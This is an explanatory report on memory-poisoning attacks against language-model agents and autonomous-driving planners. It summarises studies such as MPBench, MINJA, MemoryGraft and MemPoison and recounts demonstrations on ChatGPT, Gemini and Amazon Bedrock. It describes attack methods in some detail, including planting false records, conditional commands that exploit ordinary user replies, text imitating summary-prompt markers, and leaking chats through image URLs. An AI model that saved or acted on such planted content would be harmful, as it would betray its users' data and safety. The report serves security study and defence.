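# Security of memory in language-model agents and autonomous-vehicle planners

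## How language-model agents and driving planners use memory

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, software or a vehicle's controls, for example to search the web, edit files, answer email or choose a car's path. Many agents also keep records of earlier tasks and look up similar ones when they plan. These records help, but they also make the agent easier to attack. Someone who gets a false record into the store can change what the agent does weeks later, in a session that person never joins, and can cause a collision if the agent is planning for a vehicle.

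In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide each turn of an agent's loop into five steps: the agent observes its surroundings, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback, and may update the memory. The action depends on the observation, the task and anything retrieved from memory, all of which the model receives as a single run of text. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that nothing in the structure of that text separates instructions from data, and that the model cannot reliably tell whether a sentence came from memory, the user or another source.

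### Short-term context and long-term memory

Language models retain nothing from one run to the next. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, call them natively stateless. What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed afterwards. Any newer information has to be supplied in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. This window serves as short-term memory. It holds the conversation, tool output and the plan so far, and its contents are lost when the session ends. Some windows now hold millions of tokens (word fragments), but long inputs take a lot of computation, and Liang and colleagues note that models tend to overlook material in the middle.

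Long-term memory stores records that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. Dash and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory holds past actions and how they turned out. Its unit is the experience record, which pairs a past situation with the action taken in it and which the agent shows to the model as an example. Procedural memory holds instructions that the agent loads and follows step by step when a task matches. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most damaging kind to falsify because they govern execution directly, while the other two only inform the model's reasoning. This distinction is weaker in a driving planner, because a model that sees a similar scene together with the path a driver took has a strong hint about which path to draw next.

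### Store, write, retrieve

Dash and colleagues define an agent's memory as a triple $(S, W, R)$. $S$ is the store. The write function $W$ turns the agent's current context into an update of the store. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

Hu and colleagues divide the write operation $W$ into two stages, formation and evolution. Formation extracts candidate records from what just happened. Evolution merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards records that look useless, so a record can change after the agent first saves it. Depending on the agent, an explicit command may trigger a write, or the model may select what to save.

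$R$ also varies between agents. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. Another agent, OpenClaw, consults memory only when the model calls a search tool. An agent with thousands of stored experience records searches them by similarity, because including them all would make the input very long and costly.

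The search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, so that similar texts lie close together; a separate model, the embedder, computes it. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who attacked three agents through their stores, describe the usual arrangement. Each record has a key, which describes the past situation, and a value, which gives the response to it. One embedder $E$ converts both the new query $q$ and each stored key $r$, and the agent compares them by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

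$$\text{sim}(q, r) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(r)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(r)\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator cancels the effect of their lengths, so the similarity depends only on direction. The agent retrieves the $k$ stored records whose embeddings are most similar to that of the current situation and gives them to the model as examples. Real embeddings have far more than two entries, but in a two-entry example, a query at (3, 4) has similarities of 1, 0.96 and 0 to records at (6, 8), (4, 3) and (4, −3). With $k = 2$, the agent gives the model only the first two records.

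The formula does not account for who wrote a record or whether the action in it was good, so a false record with a suitable key ranks as high as a true one.

The same kind of search over a fixed collection of documents is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hu and colleagues reserve the term "agent memory" for a persistent store that the agent itself keeps changing. For an attacker, the two differ mostly in $W$, because a store that the agent updates by itself offers more ways in.

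### One planning step in Agent-Driver

In *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023) built a research planner called Agent-Driver around GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The design is still worth studying because later attack studies targeted it.

A planning step starts with a description of the scene. Four neural modules process the sensor data to detect objects, predict how they will move, estimate which places will be occupied, and map the lanes. The language model starts with only basic information, such as the car's own state, and decides for each module whether it needs more. If it does, it calls functions from a library of more than twenty, which return short text messages such as the position of the vehicle ahead in the same lane.

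The planner then consults its memory, which has two parts. One holds traffic rules and warnings about risky behaviour, as plain text that users can edit. The other holds experience records, which are scenes from the training portion of nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, each with the path that the human driver took. Chen and colleagues report 23,000 records. Mao and colleagues note that people can add new demonstrations by human drivers while the system is in use.

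The search for a similar experience has two stages. In the first, the planner reduces each scene to three groups of numbers: the car's own state $e$, its goal $g$ and its recent path $h$. These form one row per scene. With $Q$ for the row of the current scene and $K$ for the table of stored rows, the similarity scores are

$$Q\,\Lambda\,K^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_e, \lambda_g, \lambda_h)$$

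where the weights $\lambda$ set how much each group counts. This is a weighted inner product and not a cosine, so large numbers raise the score as well as matching directions. It also leaves out other road users. Two scenes can score as near-identical when the car moves in the same way in both, even if a pedestrian stands in the road in only one of them. (Chen and colleagues trained embedders of their own on Agent-Driver's data, so their attack results apply to a somewhat different search.)

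The second stage is meant to make up for this crudeness. The language model reads text descriptions of the top-scoring scenes and picks the one most like the present scene, along with the path recorded in it.

The model then reasons in separate calls. It first lists notable objects and how each might affect the drive, then chooses one of 31 coarse plans, which combine a behaviour such as changing lane with a change of speed. Another copy of the model, which Mao and colleagues trained further on human driving, writes the path as text, giving six points that cover the next three seconds. All three calls include the retrieved experience in their input, so a bad example can influence the plan at any of these steps.

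The last step is a collision check. The software places the car at each of the path's six points on a map of occupied space and flags the path if an obstacle lies within a safety margin. It changes only flagged paths, replacing each with one that stays close to the original but moves away from the obstacles. The map is the planner's own estimate, so the check misses any obstacle that perception missed. It also tests only for obstacles, so a needless stop on a clear road would pass.

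Memory slightly reduced collisions in Mao and colleagues' planner, and the final collision check reduced them more. They removed components one at a time from a version that used a tenth of the training data. With the collision check off and everything else in place, an average of 0.35% of planned paths collided. Removing any single component, whether one of the two memories, the function library or a reasoning step, raised that to between 0.37% and 0.42%. Turning the check back on lowered it to 0.23%.

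These figures come from an open-loop test, which compares a planned path with a recorded one without letting the plan affect what happens next. Such tests are easy to do well on. A version of the planner given only the car's own state, with no information about the road, had a collision rate of 0.32%, almost the same as the 0.31% of UniAD, an established planner with full perception. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its plan, which affects what happens next. Agent-Driver completed 91% of the distance in a closed-loop test on ten simulated routes, more than any other planner tested; VAD was second with 87%. However, Agent-Driver's driving score, which also penalises collisions and traffic violations, was lower than VAD's (57 compared with 64). Mao and colleagues could not measure how long a planning step takes, and they left open whether the system could drive in real time.

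### DiLu, which writes its own records

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) appeared two months before Agent-Driver and differs from it chiefly in $W$. DiLu drives in a simple motorway simulator that supplies the exact position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle. A template turns these numbers into text, an embedder turns the text into a key, and the planner fetches the most similar records, up to five in the experiments. Each record's value is written reasoning that ends in a decision. GPT-3.5 reads these examples, reasons about the present scene and picks one of five actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down, change lane left or change lane right. It repeats this once per simulated second for 30 seconds.

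Wen and colleagues wrote the first five records by hand. The system then adds records itself through a process they call reflection. After a drive without incident, it samples several key moments and saves them with the accompanying reasoning. After a collision, GPT-4 reviews the scene and the faulty reasoning, identifies the mistake and writes a better decision, which the system saves as a correction.

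Experience mattered far more here than in Agent-Driver. With ten runs per setting, the median run lasted fewer than 5 of the 30 steps without any examples, and 25 or more with 40 stored records. In another experiment, which started with 20 records, adding 12 from safe drives and 6 corrections raised the median from 10 steps to 24.5. Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds to compute, which is far too slow for a real motorway.

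Reflection assumes that a drive without a crash consisted of good decisions and that GPT-4's corrections are right. A risky overtaking manoeuvre that happened to end well can therefore enter memory as an example to follow. Agent-Driver avoids this problem because its records come from human drivers, but it also learns nothing from its own mistakes.

Both planners date from 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) introduces AD-Memo, which instead writes brief notes in plain language as it drives and adds them to its own later input. It uses the notes only during the drive in which it wrote them, so they are short-term memory in this report's terms.

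### Four levels of attacker access

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful records stored in an agent's memory to change its later behaviour. How realistic the attack is depends on what the attacker can access, and studies make very different assumptions about this.

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can write directly to the memory store and has full knowledge of the embedder. Their attack, AgentPoison, adds a handful of records. They argue that an attacker could gain write access when an outside company hosts the memory, or when the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attack also depends on a trigger, a phrase or scene that brings back the poisoned records or starts a hidden behaviour. The trigger has to appear in the later query, so the attacker needs some influence over the agent's input as well as its store.

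An attacker with less access can act as an ordinary user. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker only sends queries, and the agent stores the resulting records using its own write function. Those records then mislead the agent when it serves another user. The attack requires users to share a memory. The paper's recommended countermeasures include isolating memories and authenticating users properly.

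Dash and colleagues consider direct access to memory too strong an assumption for many real deployments, and they also rule out shared stores. Their attacker can only plant content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory or speak as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker must therefore rely on public documentation and trial and error.

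At the fourth level, the attacker changes only the physical scene. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), a study of agents that control vehicles and robots, gives the example of a trash bin by the roadside. The bin activates a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. The attacker needs no access to the running system, but somebody must have planted the backdoor earlier. For the variant that goes through a knowledge store, the paper assumes limited access to that store.

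*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who interferes with what the car perceives, for instance by making it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, without planting anything in memory. The attacker cannot insert free text, because a fixed template generates the scene description and only the values in it can be altered. The memories in Agent-Driver and DiLu still worsened the effects of the attack. Both planners add similar past scenes to the model's input, and these genuine records of harmless drives can support the wrong decision.

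### Why a stored attack differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. An injected instruction has an effect only while it is in the context window, so the attacker has to deliver it again after the session ends. Dash and colleagues stress that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. From then on, the agent itself retrieves the record and treats it as prior knowledge.

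By that time, the web page or email behind the record has long since left the context. Dash and colleagues found no robust way of tracking provenance (who or what supplied a record, when, and through which channel) in current systems, so the model has little information about the record's origin when it reads the record again.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning can overlap, as when an attacker injects an instruction to save something to memory. But a poisoned record need not contain any instruction. It can be a made-up company policy or an invented account of a successful task, which looks just like the material the agent is supposed to keep. Memory poisoning can persist across sessions, but it depends on more conditions than prompt injection does. The agent has to save the content the attacker wants, and the record has to be retrieved in a later session and influence the model.

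### Measures of success

Any link in that chain can fail, so it makes sense to score each one separately, as the four measures below do. The last two columns show what the two studies with explicit definitions counted.

| Measure | Meaning | Chen and colleagues | Dash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion success | Share of attempts in which the attacker's content ends up in memory | Not measured; the attacker writes directly | "Attack success rate" |
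| Retrieval success | Share of later queries that bring back poisoned records | All retrieved records must be poisoned | Not measured separately |
| Action success | Share of cases in which the agent chooses the attacker's action after retrieving poisoned records | Counted only after successful retrieval | Nearest equivalent: "retrieval success rate", the share of successful writes that change later behaviour |
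| Outcome success | Share of cases in which the attack has its intended effect on the environment | Depends on the agent; for driving, a deviation from the recorded path | Not measured separately |

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of attempts that lead to a write to memory, which happens before anything has gone wrong for the user. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of those writes that change the agent's later behaviour. When they planted invented records of past successes for HERMES to find, the first rate was 73% and the second was 35%. Multiplying the two shows that about 26% of all attempts changed what the agent did later.

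An attack's measured retrieval success rate depends heavily on how many of the retrieved records must be poisoned for a retrieval to count as a success. Chen and colleagues require all of them to be poisoned, because a language model like Agent-Driver's picks a single scene from the search results and might pick a clean one if any is present. A study that requires only one poisoned record will report a higher rate for the same attack.

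Outcome success needs the most care in driving. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the planned path $\hat\zeta$ strays too far from the recorded human path $\zeta$ over the next three seconds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t}^{t+T} \lVert \hat\zeta(s) - \zeta(s)\rVert^2\,ds > \tau$$

Here $T$ is the three-second horizon and $\tau$ is the largest average squared deviation that they regard as safe. This open-loop criterion detects when a plan deviates too far from what the human driver did, which may or may not lead to a crash.

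## How false records get into memory

Few attackers can edit an agent's store directly. The rest have to get the agent to save the false record through its normal saving routines. Dash and colleagues sorted these routines into four write channels and identified nine weaknesses that expose them to attack. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data or identify where a sentence came from. Two are in the wording of the agent's own prompts, and five are in the surrounding software.

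### The four write channels

The most direct way to put a false record into memory is an explicit instruction to remember it. The instruction triggers the write and supplies the content, which the agent saves without further reasoning. Such instructions should come only from users, but a sentence in a web page or an email can trigger the same write if it is worded like a user's request.

Many agents also have a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant or important, so anything they read can end up in memory if the model judges it worth keeping. An attacker can exploit this vague criterion with a false statement that looks useful, even if it contains no command. The model may also give as much weight to a stranger's document as to the user's own words.

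A third kind of write happens when the context window fills up or a session ends. The agent then condenses the history into a summary and saves it, a step called compaction. The software starts this write, but the compaction prompt and the model determine its content. The prompts that Dash and colleagues studied typically do not ask the model to separate trusted material from untrusted. Because a long document uses up the window, an attacker can choose a document's length so that compaction happens while a false claim is still in the window. The attacker can also repeat the claim in different words so that the model treats it as important.

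Finally, some agents, including HERMES but not OpenClaw, turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill. The write starts when the agent detects an event in its own work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user, and the model decides whether the steps are worth keeping. Nothing inspects the skill before the agent saves it, so a harmful step that an attacker inserted into the task becomes part of the skill. HERMES also revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step that causes no error can therefore become more entrenched with each use.

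The two remaining weaknesses affect every channel except skill creation. User messages, web pages, tool output and old memories all share one context window, and the system runs no check between deciding to save something and saving it.

### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure how often attacks through these channels succeed. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, reads something that contains the attacker's content. A separate language model, the judge, then checks the memory store for the attacker's message or a paraphrase of it. If the judge finds either, the agent receives a related question in a second session, and the judge checks whether its response follows the false record.

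The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases, spread over seven kinds of task such as email, web browsing and running scripts, and 2,997 harmless cases for measuring false alarms. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings. The attacks fall into six classes:

- **Explicit command:** the content tells the agent to save something.
- **Conditional command:** the instruction takes effect only after the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a question.
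- **Repetition before compaction:** the content repeats a false claim so that it survives summarising.
- **Policy-conforming fact:** the content states something false about the world or the user, without any instruction.
- **False precedent:** the content describes an invented past task that supposedly went well.
- **Skill insertion:** a harmful step enters a task that the agent then turns into a skill.

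The first three leave detectable patterns in the text, which Dash and colleagues call a strong signal, while the others look like legitimate material and have a weak signal. In the table below, "saved" is insertion success, and "then acted on" is the share of saved records that changed the agent's behaviour in the second session.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: then acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: then acted on |
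|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conforming fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
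| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

About 43% of attempts on HERMES changed what the agent did later, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. These figures come from multiplying the rate at which records were saved ("attack success") by the rate at which saved records were acted on ("retrieval success") within each class, then averaging the results. The overall averages, 50.46% for attack success and 41.05% for retrieval success, describe neither agent well because each is the midpoint between two very different agents.

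Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from their design. HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it reaches its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters sooner. It also loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search its memory. The agents differ most in insertion for false facts, which enter memory only if the agent saves them unprompted.

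Conditional commands got into OpenClaw's memory almost four times as often as plain ones. This may be because the write then follows a genuine reply from the user, which makes it look authorised.

For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark gave the agent the attacker's content as a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the content through a tool and might not have such a label.

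Later tests with other models found no consistent gap between the two agents. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) ran 310 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. With built-in memory, the full attack, from the memory write to a verified harmful effect, succeeded in an average of 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on HERMES across the three models. Including tests with three external memory systems, malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. Most of the failed attacks failed late. The agents recalled the malicious content in 76.1% of cases, but it influenced their decisions in only 53.7%. These rates are not directly comparable with MPBench's because in some cases the content arrives as a direct instruction in the conversation, which an agent has more reason to obey.

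False records seem harder to plant in some coding agents. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, which keep memory in plain text files, using four models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In exploratory attempts, outside content rarely made these agents overwrite their memory files, perhaps because the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. The main experiments began with files that already contained the attacker's text, so they provide little evidence about how often a determined attacker could get text into the files.

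### Why prompt-injection defences miss false facts

Many developers already screen incoming content for prompt injection, but this screening catches only some memory-poisoning attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, caught 38.33% with almost no false alarms. The other two were impractical because CommandSans, which caught 52.33%, also flagged 45% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged more harmless inputs than attacks.

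All four defences did worse on weak-signal attacks. PromptArmor detected 84.44% of the strong-signal attacks but only 42.50% of the weak-signal ones. These defences look for instructions in what should only be data, and a false fact contains no instructions. Suppose a document states that staff must re-enter their password on a certain website to stay connected, which reads like an ordinary network policy. Whether it is harmful depends on who runs the website and who is entitled to set the policy, and a defence can't determine either from the text alone.

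Training on examples of memory poisoning did not solve this. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell slightly and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor did slightly worse overall than the original. Dash and colleagues conclude that the limitation is structural and that records should be checked at the point of writing, when the software can compare a candidate record with what the agent is authorised to store.

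### MINJA: getting the agent to write the record

All of MPBench's attackers are outsiders who plant content for the agent to find. MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, works through an ordinary user account instead. The attacker chooses a victim term and a target term, such as two patients' ID numbers, and tries to make the agent look up the second patient when a doctor later asks about the first.

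These agents store each query together with the reasoning they produced in response. The attacker controls only the query, so the query has to lead the agent to produce the wrong reasoning itself. A plain question about the first patient would never do this, because nothing connects it to the second. MINJA links the two patients with a bridging step, a general claim such as that one patient's data has moved to the other's number.

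The attacker first asks a normal question about the victim and appends a few sentences that make this claim; the paper calls these sentences an indication prompt. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning, answers with the wrong patient's data and stores the result. This record is already false, but its query includes the appended sentences, so it may not rank highly when someone else asks a plain question.

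The attacker therefore repeats the procedure and cuts one piece from the appended text each time. The agent now retrieves its own earlier false records as examples and imitates them, so it continues to produce the bridging step even as the query says less and less about it. Let $a_v$ be the question about the victim, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the appended sentences, $b_{v,t}$ the bridging step and $R_{a_t}$ the reasoning that belongs to the target. The stored record then changes from

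$$\big([a_v, r_1, \dots, r_n],\; [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \big(a_v,\; [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]\big)$$

In the final record, the query is ordinary and only the reasoning is false. This helps the attacker because the similarity search compares queries, so a similar query from a user can retrieve the record.

The experiments covered an online-shopping agent, a health-record agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. All ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the results don't describe current models. For each pair of terms, the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries, mixed with 30 or 50 from other users. The agent produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries on average, and for more than 95% on every dataset. Later, when the victim asked about the victim term, the agent followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of cases on average. This second rate ranged from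 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. The often-quoted attack success rate of more than 70% holds for half of the settings. Answers to unrelated questions hardly got worse, except in the multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

A later attack, *InjecMEM* (2026), needs only a single interaction to plant its record.

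If each user had a separate memory store, a MINJA attacker would poison only their own. The MINJA paper argues that shared memory is common because agents benefit from a large pool of past cases, and that where memory is not shared, an attacker could take over someone's account. But an attacker who can log in as the victim has already broken a much stronger protection, and could do plenty of harm without altering the memory.

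### How much genuine records get in the way

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, objected that MINJA's conditions were idealised, because a hospital's agent would already hold many legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent with one pair of patients and 50 different versions of the indication prompt. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0% respectively.

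Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four did not significantly change the attack's success rate. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, more of the false ones reached the model, and the success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

The objection is only partly fair, because the original MINJA experiments did include records from other users. In one experiment, raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shopping test. However, none of those harmless queries mentioned the victim term. Sunil and colleagues added genuine records about the targeted patient, which are the most likely to outrank a false record when somebody asks about that patient.

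Their own test was also narrow. It used two small models from 2024 and far fewer attack queries than the original, and it measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A query that mentions a second patient's number scores as dissimilar to the victim's question on that measure, but an embedding may still place the two close together. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to attack, though they did not test one. If the agent's protection comes from genuine records about the same subject, the number of those records matters more than the total, and a new patient would have little protection.

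### MemoryGraft: false records of past successes

MINJA needs the victim to mention a particular term, but *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) does not. Its false records describe ordinary tasks that supposedly went well, and the agent retrieves them whenever a user asks for something similar.

The target was Data Interpreter, an agent from the MetaGPT project that analyses data by writing and running code. In this experiment it used GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but includes a block of code. When the agent reads the document, it runs the code, which builds a memory store and saves it to disk for later sessions. In the experiment, the store held 100 sensible records and 10 false ones. Each false record recommended a harmful shortcut, such as skipping a data check or uploading files to an outside server, and was labelled as validated and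 safe.

The agent searches this store twice, once by shared words and once by embedding, and pools up to three records from each search. A false record therefore has to rank highly in only one of the searches to be retrieved. Over 12 test queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false, although false records made up 9% of the store.

This measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopts the shortcuts, but they do not report how often. The attack also assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a stranger's document. That code could do damage immediately, which is a more urgent problem than false records in memory. The attacker wrote the whole store, including the harmless records that the false ones competed with. Srivastava and He acknowledge that the sample was small and that their attacker knows which files the agent will read.

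MPBench's false-precedent class tests the same idea without the code. Both agents saved some of the invented successes and later acted on them, so the idea also works through ordinary reading, though less reliably than one might expect from the retrieval figure.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

MINJA and MemoryGraft both benefit from a memory store that keeps text as it arrived. Many newer systems instead have a language model extract what seems worth keeping and rewrite it as short notes. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this can make an attack fail when it joins a trigger to false content. The extraction step may discard the trigger as unrelated noise. It may store the trigger and the content as separate notes, so that a search for one no longer retrieves the other. It may also reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the phrase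 in the later query. MINJA has a similar problem because it depends on a chain of reasoning that the system may shorten or split up.

Wang and colleagues compared plain storage with three rewriting systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. They used a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 harmless records in memory. By default, the attacker had one turn of conversation to plant one record. The table gives the share of test queries whose final answer followed the attacker's content, as a range over the three assistants. AgentPoison originally relied on direct access to the store, but was adapted here to work through conversation.

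| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the two older attacks on LangMem and weakened them on other systems. MINJA was far less effective than its own paper reported, even without rewriting, which fits the finding that competition from genuine records makes attacks less effective.

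Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less protection. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, they adapted MINJA so that its text reaches the agent through outside content, and tested it with GPT-5.4. The attack still changed the agent's behaviour in 45–52% of cases on LangMem and 40–53% on Mem0, so the near-zero figures do not apply to every set-up. It is hard to say which difference accounts for the gap, because they changed the attack's route and their agents also retrieved five records at a time from stores with 1,000 harmless ones.

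Zang and colleagues also measured how much rewriting hinders attackers. They tested four attacks designed for outside content, including GhostWriter. When they placed the attackers' text in the store unchanged, the agents retrieved it 93.1% of the time. After the memory system had processed the text, the rate fell to 77.9%. Attackers also face a trade-off, because tailoring the text for retrieval lowered the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. To address this, the group's own attack, PipePoison, runs drafts through local copies of a memory system and revises whatever causes the failure in each round. It succeeded in 73.4% of cases on average.

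MemPoison is designed to get false records through the extraction step. The attacker phrases the trigger and the false content as one statement in which each part depends on the other, so that the system is more likely to keep them together. When Wang and colleagues only placed the same trigger next to the content, success on Mem0 fell to zero. The attacker also adjusts the trigger to resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names word for word when they summarise. A further adjustment makes the record easy to retrieve. The attack works only if the trigger appears in a later query, for example through a document that the user asks the agent to summarise.

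Two other filters left much of the risk. One discards any record that a small language model finds statistically unlikely. At this filter's strictest setting, MemPoison still succeeded 40% of the time, and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, from 86% at the loosest setting. The other filter rewords every record before storage and every query before the search. It reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero but left MemPoison's at 77–89%.

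The choice of model made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues also attacked HERMES through its normal chat interface, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5, 84% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6 it succeeded 12% of the time, mainly because the record entered memory in only 20% of attempts. But when the same model answered questions and a separate memory system did the saving, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that safety training helps more when a model decides what to save than when it uses what it has retrieved. The two tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the inference is right, an agent that leaves saving to a separate memory system can lose most of this protection, even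 if its main model is careful.

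## Memory attacks on deployed assistants

Security researchers began planting false memories in commercial assistants soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory in 2024. Most known cases are demonstrations that researchers run on their own accounts. The known real attacks come from companies that try to plant recommendations for their own products and from a computer worm that rewrites the settings of coding assistants.

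### ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. A month later he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, described in the Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

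In one attack, the victim asks ChatGPT's Mac app to read an untrusted page or document. Hidden text in it makes ChatGPT save a lasting instruction to its memory. In every later chat, ChatGPT loads an invisible image from the attacker's server, using an address that contains the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had already built a check against such leaks, but at first only for the web version.

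An update in September 2024 closed the leak in ChatGPT's Mac app, but Rehberger pointed out at the time that web pages could still write to memory. These results are out of date because ChatGPT has changed a great deal, but they set a pattern in which the vendor limits what a poisoned memory can do without preventing the poisoning.

Google restricted memory writes, so Gemini generally did not call its memory tool while it processed untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, Rehberger bypassed this restriction by delaying the write. Gemini summarized a document about Albert Einstein and copied its hidden instructions into the summary as a conditional request, followed by a question to the user. When the user gave an ordinary reply, Gemini treated it as permission and saved the attacker's claims. When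 asked about the user's age in a later test, Gemini gave the false age it had saved. This is an example of MPBench's conditional command on a commercial product.

Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. The attack does require the user to open a hostile document and keep chatting, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it uses the memory tool. Rehberger objected that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, and recommended asking users to confirm every new memory. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, including permanent memory poisoning.

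### Amazon Bedrock and a second attack on ChatGPT

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the summary that an agent saves at the end of a session. For *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, the team built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents. The chatbot used Amazon's default prompts and had a separate memory for each user.

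The attacker persuades a user to give the chatbot a link. Hidden text on the page imitates the markers that Amazon's summary prompt places around the conversation, so part of the page seems to belong to the developer's instructions rather than the conversation. The chatbot answers the user normally because the hidden text is aimed only at the summarising step. The summary then includes the attacker's orders under an invented topic. When the user returns days later to book a trip, the chatbot makes the booking and sends its details to the attacker by opening a web address that contains them.

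Amazon responded that developers can easily prevent this by switching on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that blocks prompt injection. Unit 42 ran the attack with the filter off and reports no test with it on. It accepts that the filter and a built-in check on user input can stop this attack, and it attributes the problem to language models in general rather than to Bedrock. Amazon's claim is plausible here because the attack's text is full of instructions, but the MPBench results give less reason to expect such a filter to catch a planted false fact.

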